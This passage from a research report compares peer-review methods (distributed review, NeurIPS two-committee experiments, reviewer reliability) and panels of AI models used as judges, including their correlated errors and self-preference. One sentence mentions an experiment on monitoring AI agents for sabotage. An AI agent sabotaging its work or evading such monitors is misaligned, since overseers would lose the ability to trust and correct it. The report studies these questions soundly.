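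A real second round would probably have repeated even fewer of the original winners, because the simulated rounds reused the reviews that had picked them. Differences between proposals accounted for 8.9% of the variance in scores, and differences in how strict reviewers were accounted for 20.0%. If scores follow a bell curve, these figures imply that ten new reviewers per proposal would have picked only about three of the same winners. The same calculation predicts 5.6 repeat winners for the simulated rounds, close to the actual 5.49. The panel and the applicants therefore agreed about as much as two separate groups of applicants would have.

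Dropping each proposal's highest and lowest scores raises the share of variance between proposals to 19.1% and lowers the share between reviewers to 9.2%. Part of that improvement is automatic, because dropping those scores removes the ones that differ most. If reviewers scored at random, about 7% of the remaining variance would still appear to come from differences between proposals.

Adjusting for how strict each reviewer is would be more useful. If the Volkswagen Foundation could remove differences in strictness completely, ten reviews would be as reliable as about thirteen are now. Ranking proposals, as ALMA's reviewers do, removes these differences automatically.

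#### Time and cost

The Volkswagen Foundation reports in its summary, *Distributed Peer Review (DPR)*, that the average person spent about 60% less time reviewing, or 87% less counting the panel meeting. But 40 times as many people were involved, so the total time was more than six times as long. At an illustrative €50 an hour, the extra 1,484 hours would be worth about €74,000, most of it borne by the applicants and their employers.

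Each proposal did get more attention from the applicants, a median of 12.3 hours compared with 45 minutes to four hours under the panel. Denecke (2025), in *An experiment with Distributed Peer Review*, calculates that giving each applicant one fewer proposal to review would cut their work by 20% to 25% and leave about 7.6 reviews per proposal. By the variance figures above, the correlation between the average scores of two separate groups of applicants would then fall from about 0.49 to 0.43.

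The clearest gain was speed, because hundreds of people can review at once. Other funders have found the same. UK Research and Innovation, a public funder, plans to expand its use of the method after a trial more than halved its review time, according to the Research on Research Institute's *Democratising funding evaluation can slash the time it takes*.

#### What the applicants thought

In a survey after the decisions, 83% of funded respondents and 60% of unfunded respondents felt positive about taking part in distributed review again. Only 127 applicants answered, and funded applicants were more likely to answer, which makes the overall response look more favourable. Submissions rose by 18% in the next round, so the extra work doesn't seem to have deterred applicants, though a second chance of funding may have contributed to the rise.

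Applicants were less happy with their reviewers' expertise. About three quarters had expected the system to find suitable reviewers, but only 51% rated the expertise behind their own reviews as good. The panel may not have been much better matched, since panellists were only about as confident as applicants that they knew enough to judge what they read. Co-applicants on the same proposal often disagreed about whether a review was constructive, so these ratings are a weak guide to the quality of the reviews.

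There was little sign of cheating. A few applicants consistently scored proposals well below other reviewers did, but those scores may have been sincere, and dropping the lowest scores removed most of them. Butters and colleagues can't rule out subtler tactics.

### Two committees for the same papers

In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, tested how consistent a conventional expert committee is by having two independent committees review about a tenth of the submitted papers. In each committee, a more senior area chair oversaw the reviewers, usually at least three per paper.

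*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisits the first experiment, in which the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but only 22 papers were on both lists. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports almost the same result from the larger second experiment. The committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%, and each rejected about half of what the other accepted.

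The 23% and 50% figures describe the same decisions. Most papers are rejected by both committees, which raises the overall rate of agreement. For a funder choosing a few winners, the 50% figure matters more. Beygelzimer and colleagues also calculated how that figure would change if the conference accepted fewer or more papers.

| Share of papers accepted | Accepted papers that the other committee would reject | The same if both chose at random |
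|---|---|---|
| 3% (papers chosen for special presentation) | 89% | 97% |
| 16% | 63% | 84% |
| 23% (actual) | 51% | 77% |
| 34% | 43% | 66% |

The stricter the selection, the more the outcome depended on which committee reviewed the paper. For the special presentations, one committee chose 29 papers and the other 25, and they agreed on three. This is partly because choosing those papers involves extra judgments, such as whether a wide audience would be interested.

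Agreement within one committee was a poor predictor of the other's decision. In 24 cases, one committee unanimously accepted a paper that the other unanimously rejected. For the 2014 scores, Cortes and Lawrence estimate that, after adjusting for reviewers' strictness, half the variance in a reviewer's score was common to everyone reviewing the paper. If the other half had been independent noise, the average scores of two committees of three would have correlated at about 0.75, but the actual correlation was 0.55. Reviewers therefore seem to have agreed more with members of their own committee than with the other committee, perhaps because they had discussed the paper.

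A committee's decisions are least reliable near the cut-off, where small errors can change the outcome. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, fitted a simulation to the NeurIPS results, treating whatever reviewers agree on as a paper's quality. With three reviews each, papers between the top 3% and the top 10% get in 74% of the time, and those between the top 10% and the top 25% get in 51% of the time. About one in ten accepted papers comes from the bottom half. Using eight reviews raises the first group's acceptance rate to 90%, but takes nearly three times as much of reviewers' time.

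The foundation wants to fund ten of 100 proposals. If its expert panel were as consistent as a NeurIPS committee, a second panel would choose only three or four of the same ten. Many rejected proposals would be nearly as good as the winners, so switching to another panel, or to a crowd, could change most of the list without making it much better or worse.

Arbuzov and colleagues propose a crowd followed by a small panel, with an optional AI check before both. Authors would rank short summaries in sets of ten, with twenty authors ranking each paper. Three reviewers would then read each of the best 300 papers out of every 1,000 in full. In the simulation, this takes a little over half the current time and accepts 95.5% of the papers between the top 3% and the top 10%. But the simulation assumes that six minutes with a summary reveals as much about a paper as a full two-hour review, which seems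 optimistic. Arbuzov and colleagues report that the design still performs better even when this assumption is well off.

### How many reviewers a proposal needs

The number of reviewers needed depends on how much any two of them agree. If two reviewers' scores correlate at a, the average scores of two separate groups of k reviewers will correlate at

ka/[1 + (k − 1)a]

This correlation is the reliability of a score based on k reviewers, and it rises towards 1 as k grows. The formula resembles the earlier one for the effective number of evaluators, but it treats everything reviewers agree on as correct, including their shared errors.

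Arbuzov cites a pooled estimate of 0.34 for a single reviewer's reliability. Three or four such reviewers together would have a reliability of 0.61 to 0.67, similar to the 0.60 to 0.66 found when the US National Science Foundation had proposals reviewed a second time. The table applies the formula to that estimate and to the studies above. The agreement between two reviewers is inferred from the correlation between committees for NeurIPS, the share of pairs ranked in the same order for ALMA, and the variance figures for the Volkswagen Foundation.

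| | Agreement between two reviewers | Reliability with 3 | Reliability with 10 | Reviewers needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled estimate | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 8 |
| NeurIPS, 2014 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 10 |
| ALMA applicants | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 16 |
| Volkswagen Foundation applicants | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.49 | 41 |

So no single number is right. Astronomers who all want the same telescope agree more than historians and sociologists judging unusual interdisciplinary projects. Agreement also falls when the proposals are nearly equal in quality, because reviewers have less to agree on. Ranking them correctly is then harder but matters less.

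Extra reviewers help most when reviewers agree least. The average quality of the chosen proposals, as reviewers would collectively judge it, rises with the square root of the reliability. Going from three reviewers to ten therefore raises that average by about 17% in the first row and 48% in the last.

Butters and colleagues found in simulations that consistency kept rising slowly from three reviews per proposal to twenty, with no natural stopping point. Stafford argues in *Distributed Peer Review* that no number of extra reviews would produce a stable ranking. That seems too strong, since an average over enough reviewers from the same population does eventually settle, but even 41 reviews per proposal may be impractical.

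Stafford suspects that reviewers disagree because they apply different standards. One may care most about methods and another about possible impact. If so, adding reviewers averages those standards, and the result depends on who is in the pool. A funder that has decided what it wants could gain more by telling reviewers its priorities, or by having them score each criterion separately and choosing the weights itself, than by adding reviewers.

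### Reviewers close to the topic

In peer review, closeness to a candidate's field affects how generous evaluators are, whereas in the models of delegation it only makes them more accurate. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, randomly assigned evaluators to research proposals at a university, in 2,130 pairs. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, and also to highly novel ones. The random assignment makes it unlikely that closer evaluators simply received weaker proposals, but their lower scores weren't necessarily more accurate.

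Li (2017) tested accuracy more directly in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, using grant reviews at the US National Institutes of Health. Reviewers were better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. Their knowledge improved the choices slightly more than their bias worsened them, so excluding everyone with a connection to the topic could make the choices worse.

The studies of distributed peer review are less informative on this point, because their results don't show whether specialists ranked the proposals more accurately. At the Volkswagen Foundation, reviewers from outside a proposal's discipline gave slightly higher scores, as in the university experiment. At ALMA, other reviewers rated written comments without knowing who had written them, and found those by students and by people who knew little about the topic about as good as the rest. But the experiment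 at the European Southern Observatory found that expertise and seniority did influence the quality of reviews.

If closer reviewers are stricter but better informed, a funder should avoid assigning ten close reviewers to one proposal and ten distant reviewers to another. The first proposal's scores would be more accurate, but it might lose because they were lower. Giving every proposal a similar mix, say three specialists and seven others, would remove most of that disadvantage. Some topics may not have even three suitable specialists. Stafford points out that a very narrow field may have only a handful of researchers, all of them collaborators or rivals.

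### Whether reviewers choose the better work

Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that both accepted the papers with the most references would agree perfectly but not choose well. They add that if errors are unavoidable, it may be better for committees to make different ones, so that no type of paper is always rejected.

They also counted how many citations the 2014 papers had seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, reviewers' scores had essentially no relationship with citations (a correlation of 0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers that they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. One of the rejected papers had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

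Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than strong ones. Part of the difference arises because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a narrow range lowers any correlation. If scores predicted citations equally well across the whole range, this narrowing would lower the correlation from 0.22 to about 0.15, so it probably doesn't explain the whole drop to 0.05. However, citations are an imperfect measure of value, and acceptance at a leading conference may itself attract them.

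The evidence on grants is also mixed. EMBO, a European organisation for life scientists, cites an analysis of National Institutes of Health grants funded between 1980 and 2008, which found that grants with better review scores tended to have better publication, citation and patent outcomes. But EMBO's analysis of its fellowships found that, among high-quality applicants, those it selected did not always outperform those it rejected.

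None of this shows whether applicants or panels choose better projects. Carpenter and Corvillón did not examine what astronomers discovered with their telescope time, and it is too early to judge the projects that the Volkswagen Foundation funded. Funding both lists was a good design because it will show how projects that one system would have rejected turn out. But the applicants alone chose only seven projects, and the panel alone chose eight. If 60% of one group's projects succeeded and 40% of the other's, a standard test would need about 95 projects from each group to detect the difference reliably. That would take about thirteen rounds of the same size.

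## Panels of AI models as a cheap crowd

An extra reading by an AI model costs almost nothing, so the foundation's budget would hardly limit the size of a panel of models. The panel's accuracy would depend mainly on how good the models are and how similar their errors are.

Models also make this easier to study. Researchers can ask every model the same thousand questions, repeat the test with different instructions, or build a panel from exact copies of one evaluator.

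### Nine models, about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured how strongly errors correlate among nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models came from seven families, or groups of related models from one developer. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators.

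The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. For nine models, the formula for the effective number of evaluators gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, which matches the study's figure. Fifty models with the same correlation would be equivalent to about 2.5 independent ones, and no panel of such models could exceed 2.6.

Each of the nine models was wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on about one pair in 25,000, but they were all wrong on 5.1% of pairs. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

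The study repeated the test on three other sets of 1,000 questions.

| Task | Effective number | Majority of nine | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| More plausible of two hypotheses | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Better of two answers | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The last task is the closest to choosing between candidates, and it had the lowest effective number. The last column somewhat overstates what one model can do, because it reports whichever model turned out to be best. Qwen3-32B was best on the first set and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the second, so an organisation would have to test models on its own kind of question.

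Using models from different developers barely helped, because their errors still correlated at about 0.39, compared with 0.44 for models from the same family. The three most correlated pairs were all from different families. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

Human annotators seemed more independent. The study estimates that ten of them were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent annotators, which implies an error correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16. But this comparison favours people, because the human majority defined the correct answer. A mistake that most annotators made would count as correct, and nine models that avoided it would all count as wrong.

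### Adding a weaker judge to a strong one

In their venture tournament, Csaszar and colleagues tested AI panels against the amount each of 30 Kickstarter projects raised. Twenty models judged the same projects as the managers and investors, and each model made all 870 comparisons itself. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the amount raised and put 79% of pairs in the right order.

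Pooling rarely improved on that. The top three models together reached about 0.69, and all twenty together also fell short of 0.74. Only one pair, Gemini 2.5 Pro with GPT-5 Mini, did better, at 0.77, but the gain was not statistically significant. Combining Gemini 2.5 Pro with the best investor, whose own correlation was 0.45, gave 0.67.

Whether a second judge helps depends on how accurate that judge is and how similar the two judges' scores are. Suppose their scores correlate with the outcome at p and q, and with each other at c. If both sets of scores are on the same scale, their average correlates with the outcome at

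(p + q)/√[2(1 + c)]

When two judges are equally good, their average is better than either one unless their scores are identical. Adding a weaker judge helps only if its scores differ enough from the stronger judge's. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and the best investor, the formula gives the observed 0.67 if c, the correlation between their rankings, is 0.58, which is at the top of the range that Csaszar and colleagues report between investors and the leading models. With rankings that similar, the investor would have needed a correlation of about 0.58 with the outcome, instead of 0.45, for the average to match the model alone. If the two rankings had correlated at only 0.2, the average would have reached about 0.77.

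A similar calculation explains the result for the panel of twenty. The average model's correlation with the outcome was about 0.51. Twenty such models could reach 0.74 together only if their rankings correlated with one another at about 0.45 or less. Most of the GPT-5 variants correlated with one another at 0.80 or higher.

But an organisation choosing in advance might not have picked Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Csaszar and colleagues repeated the tournament with 26 new projects, the models' accuracy in the two rounds correlated at about 0.54, so past performance was only a moderate guide. A panel may therefore beat the model an organisation would have chosen, even if it loses to the model that turns out to be best.

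Two other studies also picked the best panel after seeing the results, and it still did little better than the best single model. In *SLMJury* (2026), models judged whether answers were correct. The best of ten three-model panels was right 89.61% of the time, and the best single model 89.55%. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, compared AI judges with ten physicians. They tried every panel of three, five or seven models from a pool of seven, and the best panel agreed with the physicians about as closely as the best single model did (0.695 and 0.694, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

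Giving better models more weight should reduce the dilution. *Who can we trust?* (2026) proposes estimating each model's reliability from the judgments themselves. But in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, established methods of weighting and combining votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected of independent voters.

### Discussion between models

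Discussion reduced shared error in the human groups of five described earlier. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas tried a similar procedure with three small models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each model first answered alone and gave a short reason. The three then exchanged brief messages for up to ten rounds to try to agree on an answer.

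In the first experiment, the models estimated the number of plastic disks in a photographed jar. The average of a group's first three estimates was typically off by a factor of about 2.8, and the estimate the group agreed on after discussion by a factor of about 2.5. In another, the models forecast 44 results at the 2026 football World Cup. Discussion again beat averaging, and the pooled group forecasts were about as accurate as betting market prices, although the models had no current news about the teams. Discussion also did better in an experiment on monitoring AI agents for sabotage.

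The peer-review experiment is harder to interpret because it treated the human reviewers' decisions as the correct answers. The models rated 100 papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference in 2024, half of them accepted for oral presentation and half rejected. Discussion brought their ratings closer to the reviewers' decisions. However, the two-committee experiments showed that a second set of NeurIPS reviewers would have made many different decisions. Discussion therefore made the models better at predicting reviewers' decisions, but not necessarily at recognising good papers.

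Groups of three copies of one model gained nothing from discussion in either experiment that tested them, probably because copies tend to make the same mistakes. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports the same contrast between mixed and same-model groups in forecasting. It also describes evidence that giving each model different information prevents herding. The foundation could try this by giving one model the methods section and another the related literature, though each model would then have less information about the whole proposal.

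In three of the four experiments by Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues, averaging the best model's independent answers beat the mixed groups' discussions. Google's model was best for the jars and the football, and Anthropic's was best for the papers. The researchers conclude that mixed discussion is useful because nobody has to know beforehand which model is best. That argument is weaker for an organisation that has enough past cases to test the models.

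*SLMJury* found that debate made models less accurate. The best debate between different models scored 3.3 percentage points below its strongest member. This is consistent with the other experiments, because a discussion can improve on its members' average and still be worse than its best member.

Variety may be more useful among the candidates than among the judges. In *When Agents Disagree*, Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026) had teams of models answer 42 tasks and compared the results with a single model's answers. When AI judges picked the best answer from a mixed team, the chosen answers had a win rate of 81%. With a team of identical models the rate was 51%, because the judges had almost nothing to choose between. Blending the mixed team's answers into one gave only 18%. The effects shrank by 53% to 67% when models that hadn't picked the answers did the scoring, so judges that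 evaluate their own choices can make a selection method look much better than it is.

### Models that favour their own answers

Models on a panel sometimes judge their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models from four families answer 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing who had written them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models ranked it. All eight models did this, including those whose answers ranked among the worst.

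Hiding the names therefore doesn't remove the favouritism. Revealing them reduced it slightly, by about 0.09 positions. Giving the models explicit scoring criteria didn't remove it either.

Pooling dilutes this bias as long as the judges favour different answers, as with the Coloplast employees who favoured their own ideas. If the panel includes each competing model once, each answer gets one ranking biased in its favour, and much of the bias cancels.

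But the bias also extends to other models in the same family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, studied four families of older models with downloadable weights. No model judged its own answers, yet judges gave answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges gave the same answers. Part of the reason seems to be that text from the same family was more predictable to the judge. Adjusting for this reduced the estimated bias by 61%. Replacing a panel balanced across families with one of a different make-up changed the winner or produced a tie in 18.5% of comparisons.

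Awuni and colleagues found an even larger problem with the order of the answers, since swapping them reversed the verdict in 55.4% of comparisons. An organisation that asks for pairwise judgments should therefore present each pair in both orders, as the venture tournament did.

AI judges often, but not always, favour their own answers. Philipp and colleagues found this self-preference in four of five models, while the fifth judged its own answers more harshly than other judges did. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two model families favoured their own outputs and a third disfavoured its own. *CAREBench* (2026), which tests models on child safety, found no strong pattern of self-preference.

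This matters to the foundation if applicants use AI to write their proposals. An AI judge from the same model family might favour those proposals, and fifty readings by that judge would all have the same bias.

Using different models in a panel is the obvious precaution, and varying their instructions also helps. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested panels of three different models whose prompts and rating scales could also differ. These panels reduced average bias by 37.0% in sentiment ratings and 34.6% in toxicity ratings, more than panels whose members shared one prompt and scale. Some of this gain may not carry over to selection, because a bias that shifts every candidate's score equally doesn't change their ranking.

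### Whose judgment to grade a model against

Studies of AI judges usually measure how well the judges agree with people, and the result can depend entirely on which people. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 summaries of 100 news articles, written by 16 computer systems. Three experts and five online crowd workers had rated every summary for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, and Narayanan had an AI model rate them too. The table gives the range of correlations across the four criteria.

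| Whose ratings | Correlation with experts | Correlation with crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | 0.43 to 0.61 | 0.03 to 0.07 |
| One member of the same panel, against the rest | 0.60 to 0.93 | 0.61 to 0.63 |
| Average of the other panel | 0.01 to 0.07 | 0.01 to 0.07 |

The members of each panel agreed with one another, but the two panels hardly agreed. Using a model 64 times larger raised the average correlation with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55, but the correlation with the crowd stayed near zero.

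The crowd's average ratings had a reliability of about 0.83, by the formula from the section on peer review. Reliability that high is usually considered good, so checking it would not have revealed the problem.

The crowd's ratings depended partly on which article a summary covered, but not on which system had written it. The system accounted for 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings. The crowd's ratings were therefore almost no help in choosing the best of the 16 systems, and hiring more workers would not have changed that.

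This doesn't prove the experts were right. They rated the summaries twice and could see one another's first scores before the second round, which probably increased their agreement. Narayanan could not explain why the panels differed.

*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) also compared models, crowd workers and experts on these four criteria. Two AI judges agreed with the experts more than the crowd did on every criterion except fluency, where both the judges and the crowd had negative agreement with the experts. The agreement measure penalised differences in overall score level, and the AI judges scored fluency much lower than the experts did. The researchers could recover the experts' fluency ratings fairly well from the models' internal activity. Like the online workers in the key-pressing study, the AI judges may therefore have been better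 at telling candidates apart than their scores suggest.

Combining the two panels would hide their disagreement, and a plain average of all eight people would give the crowd five votes and the experts three. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates each person's rating habits, and could distinguish the experts from the crowd workers without being given their roles. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) warns that pooling human labels when raters disagree often makes AI judges appear to match or surpass people.

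The comparison also has to measure people and models against the same people. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) first compared the average of five models with the average of three people, but compared a single person with just one colleague. On that comparison, the models' average seemed closer to the human consensus than the single person did. When the study compared both with the same two people, the models' advantage disappeared on the more subjective criteria. Where the models shared an error, averaging more of them only brought the result closer to that error.

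It isn't safe to rely on one AI model to check another. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), two AI judges of literature reviews agreed with each other more than 70% of the time on every criterion, even those on which they agreed poorly with experts. The study suggests that both favoured polished writing over well-supported claims.

A company predicting sales could reasonably grade its AI judge against consumers' judgments, while a funder looking for sound methods would need to grade its judge against specialists'. Both should check whether the judge can rank candidates from the same round and, where possible, test it against later outcomes. On research ideas, the best recent model agrees with experts about as well as they agree with each other. Three experts in *InsightPro* (2026) scored 72 ideas, and their scores correlated at 0.57 on average. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with theirs at 0.59,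 and the smaller Qwen3.8-27B's at 0.43. The experts and the models all agreed least on whether an idea was sound.
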